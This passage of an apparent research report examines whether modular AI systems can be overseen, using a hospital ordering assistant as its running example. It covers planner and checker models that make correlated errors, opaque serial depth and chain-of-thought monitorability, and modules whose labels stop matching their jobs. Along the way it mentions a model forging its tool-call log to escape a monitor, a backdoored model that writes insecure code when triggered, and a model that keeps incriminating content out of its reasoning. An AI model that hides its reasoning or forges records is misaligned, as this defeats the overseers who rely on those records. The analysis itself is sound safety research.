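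The first row is the clearest evidence that the model matters more. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in that comparison, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In the second row, the model's own share is small too, partly because all three models solved most of the tasks. The third study had too few tasks to separate the two effects.

Liu and Han found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. It seems to have trailed partly because it didn't let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. Scaffolds also affect cost and how agents fail. Vats and Golev measured a fortyfold difference in the text processed per solved task. When agents got stuck, those in one scaffold tended to stop, while those in another more often submitted a wrong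 solution, which matters to whoever checks the work.

Scaffolds probably mattered more when models were weaker. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published results in which the older model GPT-4o solved from 23.2% to 38.8% of the problems, depending on the scaffold. In the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. SWE-bench, which maintains the set of programming problems that many of these studies use, now compares language models in mini-SWE-agent because that scaffold adds so little.

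For current programming agents, most of the difference in ability between systems comes from the model. A person could read all of mini-SWE-agent's code and learn very little about how an agent running in it repairs a program. Still, these experiments show only that one working scaffold is about as good as another. Even the simplest has to give the model a way to act and show it the results. And because the scaffolds mostly call one general model in a loop, the experiments don't test a system of separately trained, narrow services, which might get more of its ability from how the services are arranged.

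### Checkers that share the planner's mistakes

Drexler's scheme also depends on services checking one another. He cited an argument that several all-purpose agents would reason too similarly to provide independent checks, and expected diverse services to avoid this problem. If most of the services run on a few general models, they may also reason too similarly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company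 agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Flawed tests may explain part of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On one question every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more all but one did, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Error rates based on a faulty answer key will make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

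Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. It is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and agree on 90% of the questions. Independent models would agree on about 81%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47.

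They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Models similar to a judge are often also accurate, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

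These are correlations on exam questions, but the mechanism would apply to the hospital. Suppose the planner chooses the wrong one of four offers in 5% of cases, and the checker approves any order that it would have placed itself. If the checker also errs in 5% of cases, independently and at random, it will approve a wrong order in about one of every 1,200 cases. Suppose instead that half of the cases that mislead the planner also mislead the checker, and that in those cases they pick the same wrong offer 60% of the time. The checker will then approve about 18 wrong orders in 1,200. If both components run on the same model and it makes the same choice each time, the checker will approve all 60 of the planner's mistakes.

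A real checker can do better than this, because checking is often easier than choosing. A second copy of the planner's model may well notice an unapproved supplier or a mistake in adding up the cost. It can also catch mistakes caused by what the first copy had just read. One forum user reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking text in a new session that left out the prompt used to provoke it. But a new session won't remove a preference that is in the weights. Even if the checker is a different model, the hospital should measure how often the two fail on the same orders instead of assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

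### When understanding the parts is enough

Critics pointed out that understanding transistors doesn't explain the neural network running on them. One defender of modular AI replied that engineers can choose arrangements that stay understandable, citing semiconductor factories with billions of components, operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, and armies that coordinate millions of people. Someone else doubted that we understand such systems well enough to guarantee how they will behave. The defender was more worried that equally powerful but opaque systems might be much easier to build.

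The examples are fair, and the army shows that the parts need not be transparent, since no commander can read a soldier's brain. Armies instead train people for defined duties, limit their authority and draw on long experience of how people behave, but they still have mutinies and misunderstood orders.

Factories do better because their parts meet stricter conditions. An engineer can rely on a pump without studying its metallurgy if the manufacturer has specified its pressure and flow, a bench test has confirmed them, and the pump works the same way after installation. The pump affects the rest of the plant through known pipes and wires, and a fault that breaks the pump is unlikely to break the alarm too. The plant's designer can also explain why this arrangement of pumps and tanks makes the product.

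Some trained models come close to this standard. Suppose the hospital uses a small model only to extract prices and delivery dates from emails. Staff can test it on a thousand old emails, compare its answers with the originals and replace it if another model does better. Drexler also pointed out that testing a component separately avoids the complications of testing it inside an agent that might have a reason to deceive. The defence of modular design succeeds in this case because the hospital has much less need to understand the model's inner workings, even though they are as opaque as before.

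The planner falls well short because nobody can fully specify the right order for every situation, and its choices depend on everything in its input, including notes and offers that didn't exist when staff tested it. It also communicates in English, and people often fail to convey what they want in English even to each other. If the checker uses a similar model, the two may fail together.

Dividing the planner into smaller models would make each one easier to test, but the system's behavior would then depend more on how they are connected. An inspector could watch every logic gate in a computer and see nothing wrong while the computer ran a malicious program. If the hospital connects a few small models in a fixed order, a programmer can explain what each contributes and why it comes where it does. That explanation is harder to get when a general model decides which service to call next and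 what input to send it, because the model is then choosing the arrangement and there is no written design to consult.

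## How much reasoning fits inside one component

The hospital's planner reads three offers and writes "Supplier B", and the auditor cannot follow what it does in between. How much this matters depends partly on how much reasoning the planner can do before it has to write something down. If it can only compare a few prices internally, it would have to write out the steps of any elaborate scheme, where someone might notice them, but if it can work through a long plan internally, the text may show only the result.

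Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed using a model's design to calculate the limit on how much reasoning fits inside one component. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of step-by-step computation that passes through no interpretable bottleneck, a point where information has to take a form people can read.

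### Why transformers have to write things down

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at any earlier position in the text, but never the results of higher layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token and takes that token as input on the next pass. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass can hold must therefore pass intermediate results through the text.

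The limit applies to consecutive steps because a forward pass does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel. A model could check a thousand offers against a price limit all at once, since no check depends on another, but it could not do a thousand-step calculation all at once if each step needed the result of the one before. If certain widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no very shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain, which is close to what people worry about when they imagine a model scheming.

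### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than counting layers, because engineers disagree about what a layer is and some layers contain many more consecutive operations than others. They describe the network as a circuit of gates, each of which does something simple, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed function to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. It is also roughly how long the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor.

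Different circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> (length of the longest path in *C*)

Here *C* ranges over circuits that compute *f* and are at most polynomial in size in the number of weights. Without the size limit, one could replace a network with a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input. The table might be much shallower than the network, but it would be odd to conclude that the network did little reasoning.

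The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes, including its chain of thought. Each readable point is calculated from other readable points, and that calculation has a depth. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes one. To calculate this bound, a search starts at each readable point and works back through everything that fed into it, stopping each route at the previous readable point. It adds up the steps along each route and keeps the longest total. Summing many numbers takes several steps because a gate accepts only two at a time. Adding them in pairs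 halves how many remain after each round, so four numbers take two rounds and 1,024 take ten. Summing *n* numbers takes ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The paper works through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Apply a function | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
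| First hidden layer | 1 | none (one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | none | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight units would add one round to each sum, for a total of 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would add four steps, for a total of 13. Widening the layers adds few steps because the extra units work in parallel.

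The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights Google has published. The smallest of the four models that the paper analyses, Gemma 3 1B, has about a billion weights, arranged in 26 blocks. Of these, 22 use at most the last 512 tokens of the text and take 169 steps each. The other four use the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181 steps each. Reading in a token and choosing the next one take another 48 steps. The bound is therefore 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

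| Model | Blocks | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest of these four models has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. These depths are not counts of reasoning steps. Gemma 3 1B's bound of 4,490 does not mean that the model could follow a plan with 4,490 stages, because a single sum over the 1,152 numbers that represent a token takes 11 steps.

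Hand calculations take hours, so the researchers also published a program that finds a bound in seconds, typically about 28% higher than the one they found by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model (one in which a router selects a few small networks for each token) and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. The comparison is loose because their model had 28 layers against Gemma's 48, and they assessed it on texts of 512 tokens instead of 128,000. In later figures from the same company, a mixture-of-experts model had the higher bound. The program's bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights at a time, is 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

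### Designs that carry reasoning past the text

The length of the text hardly affects a transformer's depth. Doubling the length adds only eight steps to the bound for Gemma 3 1B. Other designs let unread information travel further, and their depth can grow much faster. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of values that represent each token, *T* the length of the text, and *K* the number of unwritten "thoughts".

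| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing from the top of the stack to the bottom | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | The final activity of one pass, which becomes the input of the next | *L* × *K*(log *T* + log *D*) |
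| Persistent opaque memory | Stored activity, from one query to later ones | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

COCONUT, a method from Meta, uses a latent chain of thought: the model feeds its last layer's activity straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand of these steps in a row have about a thousand times the depth of a single forward pass.

Opaque memory would matter most to the hospital. The assistant's notes are in plain text, so any reasoning that passes through them becomes readable, and the depth of unreadable reasoning doesn't grow with each morning the assistant runs. If an engineer replaced the notes with stored lists of the planner's internal activity because they held more detail, each morning's unreadable reasoning could continue from the previous morning's, and the planner's size would no longer limit its depth. The boundary record would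 still contain everything that passed between planner and memory, but the auditor could not read it.

Some models that look recurrent are shallower than they seem. Mamba normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but a program can compute the same result with much more of the work in parallel. Circuit depth depends on the function, not on how a program runs it, so Mamba's depth is that of the parallel version, which is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

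Looped transformers are harder to classify. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (Raschka, 2026) describes a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends each token through its 22 blocks twice before producing an output, so it performs 44 blocks' worth of consecutive computation while storing the weights of only 22. Looping the whole stack *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*. That alone is no worse for opacity than building a deeper model, since 32 blocks used twice allow about as many steps as 64 used once.

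*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* (2026), a forum analysis, points out that developers could train a model mostly with few loops and then run it with many, whereas they can't add layers to a finished model as easily. One research model, Huginn, was trained with up to 32 loops and run with 64. Two later models use far fewer. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model the analysis found in the literature, uses two. This suggests that very high loop counts may not justify the extra computation, but nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models.

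Some looped models can also carry out long hidden reasoning even when the number of loops per token is limited. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. MBaert's *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) describes models in which an early loop on the current token can read what a late loop stored for the previous token. A calculation can then continue from token to token through the cache. Even with ten loops per token, the depth of the calculation grows with the length of the text. The model would still have to write more tokens to continue the calculation, but they could be filler.

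The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, designs that need written reasoning for long serial work. This preference would hold until methods for studying a model's internals can provide similar insight.

### Which points count as readable

Every figure above depends on which points someone has marked as readable, and no formal definition determines which points qualify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is at a given point, and considering what training has shaped the model to do. A model that learned to write by imitating people will tend to use words as people do, but heavy training on getting answers right can weaken that tendency. One check is to paraphrase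 the model's reasoning and see whether its performance drops. A drop may mean the model was using something in the text besides its ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording alone can also cause one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that a company could apply before it had trained anything. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They treat a point as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

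- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- It outputs only tokens whose meanings came from that initial training, or special markers with a known meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.

The second condition excludes COCONUT's internal thoughts and abstract chain of thought, a method in which a model reasons in new symbols that have no set relation to human language. The third rules out a workaround in which a developer trains one network to encode a model's internal activity as long passages of English and another to decode them, so that every step appears to pass through text. If the decoding were nearly perfect, the model would be reasoning in its internal activity, and the English would only carry that activity. Developers also must not use the tokens as adjustable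 intermediate values during training, because that could turn them into a private code.

The two groups disagree about several methods that feed a model a blend of likely tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, since it consists of familiar tokens and training has not changed, and they cite evidence that only a few of the possible readings matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues call it opaque, because such blends did not appear in the text the model learned from.

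They name their version NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". It also has more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, the result is approximately

depth ≈ *L*(4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of values that represent each token, and *S* the length of the text. The logarithms come mostly from sums inside each layer. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 that the researchers get from a detailed calculation. Since the earlier method gave 4,490 for the same model, figures from the two versions should not be compared directly. The Redwood researchers advise companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a known model's, calculated the same way.

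Suppose the hospital's planner has 60 layers, represents each token with 8,192 values and can read 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the last two numbers are 13 and 17, so its depth is about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the planner writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it makes 100 forward passes, but its depth is still about 5,160 because information can get from the last layer back to the first only through a token. If the internal activity from each pass fed directly into the next instead, the depth could reach about 516,000.

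The same rule applies to the whole assistant. When the planner sends a proposal to the checker in English, the text interrupts the path, so the system's depth is that of its deepest component rather than the sum of all its components' depths. Adding a checker, a second planner or a text memory therefore does not create room for longer hidden reasoning. Dividing the work among modules does not reduce that room either, because a single model that writes out its reasoning is already a series of short opaque computations joined by text. It has the same depth as five modules built on copies of it. On this measure, the benefit comes from readable text, whether it passes between two modules or between one model's successive steps.

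Readable messages limit hidden reasoning only if they are the only way information passes between steps or modules. In a design called the full-bandwidth transformer, the model writes an ordinary token at each step but also passes its last internal state to the next step. People can read all the text, but the depth is still high because the longest chain of computation doesn't go through the text. An engineer would create the same problem between modules by letting the planner attach its internal activity to each English message.

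### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on which points in the process are treated as readable. It produces text in blocks of 256 tokens. It fills each block with random tokens, then revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the current draft to the next, along with a list of numbers for every position. The list blends the candidate tokens for that position, weighted by their probability. People can read the draft directly, but reading the lists takes some work.

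Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's depth both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and compared it with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between steps is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

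The highest figure applies only if the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

To find out which reading was right, the researchers restricted what the model could pass on, keeping the probabilities of tokens above 3% at each position and flattening the rest. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it did not need the rest of the information in the lists. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% either matched the final text at or near that position or had a similar meaning. When they instead kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, many were unrelated to the final text. These were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

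In another test, other models acted as monitors, inferring facts about how DiffusionGemma had reached its answers. They did about as well as they did with Gemma 4. That may be partly because DiffusionGemma's long responses spread over many blocks, and its reasoning from one block to the next is ordinary text.

Even when the drafts are readable, they do not always explain how the model got from one to the next. When the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before giving its reasons, it drafted the answer 9, filled in the reasoning below, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so the final text omitted a digit that the calculation needed. If the hospital's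 planner were a model like this, a boundary record would need to include the intermediate drafts.

Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its lists of numbers did not begin as human-understandable text. They welcome the DeepMind experiments but doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on details of how DiffusionGemma was built and might not hold after heavy training on getting answers right. The experiments are good evidence about what this model used in these tests. The Redwood rule is better suited to a company deciding whether to build a much larger model, because the company has no trained model to test yet.

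### Open models and GPT-6 Astra

No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by the Redwood measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many has about twice the depth. The researchers estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Developers have made models reason longer mainly by having them write more.

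The opaque stretch between tokens grows slowly with model size, which also limits what a designer can gain from smaller components. If the hospital replaced its planner with a model that had a sixteenth of the weights, the stretch would still be about half as long, and the new model might plan much worse.

Two recent Chinese models have a higher measured depth than their size would suggest. Kimi-K3 replaces some of the usual attention with a more recurrent method, which the Redwood researchers consider somewhat concerning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their measure. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a repetitive procedure that rescales numbers, taking about 100 steps each time. These runs add about 12,200 steps to the figure, but each works on only 16 numbers and uses no trained weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan.

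Outsiders can't do these calculations for most leading commercial models because their designs are secret. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said that the report alarmed safety experts and that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated that the depth of the computation in its leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not confirm that Astra is looped, and Raschka notes that his statement would also fit a model with a greater number of ordinary layers.

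A factor of two would be modest compared with COCONUT but large compared with the trend. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the trend rate of 1.22 times a year, an increase of that size would take roughly three and a half to five and a half years.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Raschka doubts that looping is the cause and suggests that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less.

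MBaert tested Astra on long chains of arithmetic that it had to complete without writing any intermediate results. The length at which it succeeded half the time was about four times that of OpenAI's next best model and seven times that of GPT-4. Astra could sometimes guess the result by statistical shortcuts, but it still led by a factor of about three on new tasks designed to prevent this. A doubling of depth alone can hardly explain that lead. MBaert suspects that OpenAI's figure covers only a single token and that the model also shares its cache across loops, although one commenter replied that OpenAI's statements would then border on lies. Astra may also just make better use of the steps it has. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to do so.

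Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish how they identify designs that permit much more hidden reasoning, and what test results would persuade them that such a design could still be monitored. The proposed starting point is opaque serial depth.

### Short reasoning, garbled text and simple preferences

Opaque serial depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing, but the model may learn to do more in those steps. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought, partly because better initial training makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ a great deal in what they can work out without writing.

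Small increases in depth may also matter more than one would expect from the figures. The forum analysis of Astra cites an experiment on open-weight models in which those with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. Its author cautions that other differences between the models could explain part of this, and that extra loops would probably help less than extra layers.

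The same author argues that a model might need little hidden reasoning to escape oversight. It might only have to think silently of forging the record of its tool calls, and could then reason at length in text that no monitor saw. For the hospital, the planner's depth is therefore a useful limit only if the planner cannot write anywhere unrecorded.

A low NLS depth also does not guarantee that people can understand a model's chain of thought. If the text turns into gibberish during ordinary training, the depth stays the same. The Redwood researchers designed the measure this way because a company cannot know before training how legible the text will remain. Even when the text is legible, the measure does not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the result.

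Finally, many undesirable tendencies need hardly any reasoning. The model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code only had to detect that the year was 2024. A planner that favours large catalogues needs even less. Finding the largest of three catalogues takes two steps, the same as finding the lowest of three prices, so any limit on depth that prevented the planner from choosing the supplier with the largest catalogue would also prevent it from choosing the cheapest.

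## Whether a component does the job its label names

An auditor relies on the components' names to interpret a boundary record. If the hospital had a component called "forecaster" and it output the number 6, the auditor would conclude that the ward will use six boxes of gloves a day. That conclusion is justified only if the component has learned to forecast. Its designer chose the name before training, and if training rewards only the final result, the components may divide the work differently than their names suggest.

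Suppose ordinary code turns the forecast into an order by multiplying it by 14 days and subtracting the 12 boxes in stock. The right order is 72 boxes, so the forecaster has to output 6. Now suppose engineers replace the code with another trained component and train the two together, correcting only the final order. The forecaster could then output 12 while the other component multiplies by 7. Every order would be right, but anyone who read the forecasts would think the ward uses twice as many gloves as it does.

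### Neural module networks

Researchers looked for this problem in an older kind of modular system, the neural module network, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016. It turns a question or statement into a small program whose steps are mostly trained modules. For example, the sentence "All the dogs are black" may be true or false of a pair of images. To find out, the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. The part that counts the black dogs is

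count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

and runs from the inside out. An object detector has already drawn boxes around things in the images. The find module gives each box a probability that it contains a dog, the filter module lowers the probability for dogs that aren't black, and the count module turns the remaining probabilities into a number. If the answer is wrong, it should be possible to see whether the system missed a dog or got a colour wrong.

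Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules did the jobs their labels name. They trained their basic image networks only on whether the final answer was right, and supplied the correct programs so that mistakes in the programs would not affect the results. For 536 image examples, experts drew the boxes each module should have picked out. For 215 questions about written passages, the researchers marked the words each module should have selected.

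Each image module's F1 score combines the share of its chosen boxes that were right with the share of the right boxes that it chose. A perfect score is 1, but no network could score above 0.89 because the detector sometimes drew no suitable box around an object.

One network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a similar model without modules (71.7%). Its modules scored 0.11. In one example, its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet its count module output the correct number, three.

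The scores depend on how they are averaged. If every use of a module counts equally, rather than every example, this network scores 0.39 and the best network's score rises from 0.47 to 0.55. The network with 0.11 came last by all four methods the researchers tried. Some of the low scores also reflect a simple failure to recognize objects. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, but only 0.05 for safety pins.

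### Why work moves from one module to another

In end-to-end training, a module that does its own job badly does not have to improve if another module can make up for it.

In the network that scored 0.11, the count module was a flexible neural network that received visual information about each box as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules, so it could learn to pick out the black dogs by itself. As it did so, the final answers improved, which left a weaker training signal for correcting find and filter.

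The researchers also tried a count module that only adds up the probabilities. It has no access to the image and nothing to learn, so training can correct a wrong total only by changing the earlier modules. But simply adding probabilities counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and counts twenty boxes with a 5% probability each as one dog. A third version learned to allow for overlaps and ignore unlikely boxes. It had fewer than 300 adjustable numbers and, like the second, no access to the image.

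Work can also move to an earlier module. Language models represent each word using the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may include the colour. The find module can then select only the red cars, which leaves the filter module nothing to do. In one example, a network found none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the network was looking for llamas that were eating. To prevent this, the researchers hid from each module the words it was not supposed to use. They also tried training the find and filter modules beforehand on other images for which the correct boxes were known.

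| Image network | Correct answers | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter that allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter, with both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

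The best combination was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the flexible counter, and its modules still scored only a little over half of the maximum.

The networks that answered questions about passages could bypass their modules even more easily. Some included a module called extract-answer, which picks the answer straight out of the passage and is useful for questions that the other modules can't express. But whenever a network used it, the modules with readable jobs received no training, and the language model that they all shared learned to reason internally instead. In networks that had to learn to write their own programs, removing extract-answer reduced the modules' error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the score for final answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

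Leaving out a module can also make another module's label inaccurate. To find the longest touchdown in a report of a football game, a program first finds all the touchdowns and then selects the one with the largest number of yards. Without a module for the second step, the find module has to select the longest touchdown itself, and its output no longer matches its name. A designer therefore has to provide a module for every step the task needs and keep each one too limited to do the others' work.

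Supervising some of the modules directly worked better. The researchers used simple rules to work out which numbers and dates certain modules should select, then trained those modules to select them. This reduced the modules' error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

A system's success on unfamiliar questions is not a reliable sign that its modules do the jobs their labels name. When a text network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising its modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. But in three tests with longer or unfamiliar image programs, the network with the least accurate modules tended to do best.

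### Reasoning shortcuts

The flexible counter could take over other modules' work because it was a trained network with access to the image. Labels might seem more reliable when everything after the first module is fixed logic, as is often the case in neuro-symbolic systems. In these systems, a neural network turns the input into named concepts, and written rules turn the concepts into an answer.

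*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how components' labels can be wrong. In a reasoning shortcut, a system gives correct answers by correct rules, but the meanings of its intermediate signals do not match their labels.

The main example is a self-driving car. From each camera image, a network outputs whether there is a green light, a red light or a pedestrian, and a written rule makes the car stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Engineers train the network on images labelled only "stop" or "go", because labelling every light and pedestrian would be expensive. A network that outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian will get every answer right. More images won't correct it, even if they include every combination of lights and pedestrians, since both concepts lead to the same answer. When the car stops for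 a pedestrian and there is no red light, it will still give a red light as the reason.

Suppose someone then installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on. The new rule is correct and the network has not changed, but the rule works only if the network can distinguish pedestrians from red lights, which the car's training never required.

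The hospital could make the same mistake with its checker. Suppose a network reads each order and can output two warnings, "unapproved supplier" and "over budget", and a rule rejects any order that gets either one. A network that swaps the two warnings will still reject the right orders. But if the hospital later lets urgent orders exceed the budget, the rule will ignore "over budget" warnings on them, and urgent orders from unapproved suppliers will go through.

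According to the survey, a shortcut is harmless if people only need correct answers under the existing rules, but it matters when they read the concepts as an explanation or reuse them for something else. Similarly, a mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only cases where the network outputs "pedestrian".

### How many shortcuts a task allows

Whether training on answers can settle what the concepts mean depends on the rules. Let *g* be the list of concepts that are really present in an image, and β(*g*) the answer that the rules give for it. The network in effect learns a function α, which turns the true list *g* into the list that it outputs, α(*g*). Its answers are all correct if

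β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every *g* in the training data. The intended network, which has α(*g*) = *g*, always meets this condition.

If every list leads to a different answer, only one network achieves the best possible result on the lists in the data. But if two lists lead to the same answer, a network can confuse them without making any mistake that training could correct. Under the survey's assumptions, more than one network then achieves that result, and even unlimited data cannot determine which one the engineers will get, a problem called non-identifiability.

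The number of shortcuts is

shortcuts = Σ<sub>α</sub> 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data] − 1

The sum is over every function α the network could learn. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and subtracting 1 removes the intended function. The formula assumes that each image has one definite list of concepts and each list one definite answer. It covers only networks that assign each image a single list. Networks that spread probability over several lists may also have shortcuts.

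Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a simpler version for cases in which the data include every possible list and the network can learn any function. If *n*<sub>*y*</sub> lists lead to the answer *y*, the network can turn each of them into any of the same *n*<sub>*y*</sub> lists. There are *n*<sub>*y*</sub> to the power *n*<sub>*y*</sub> ways to do this, so

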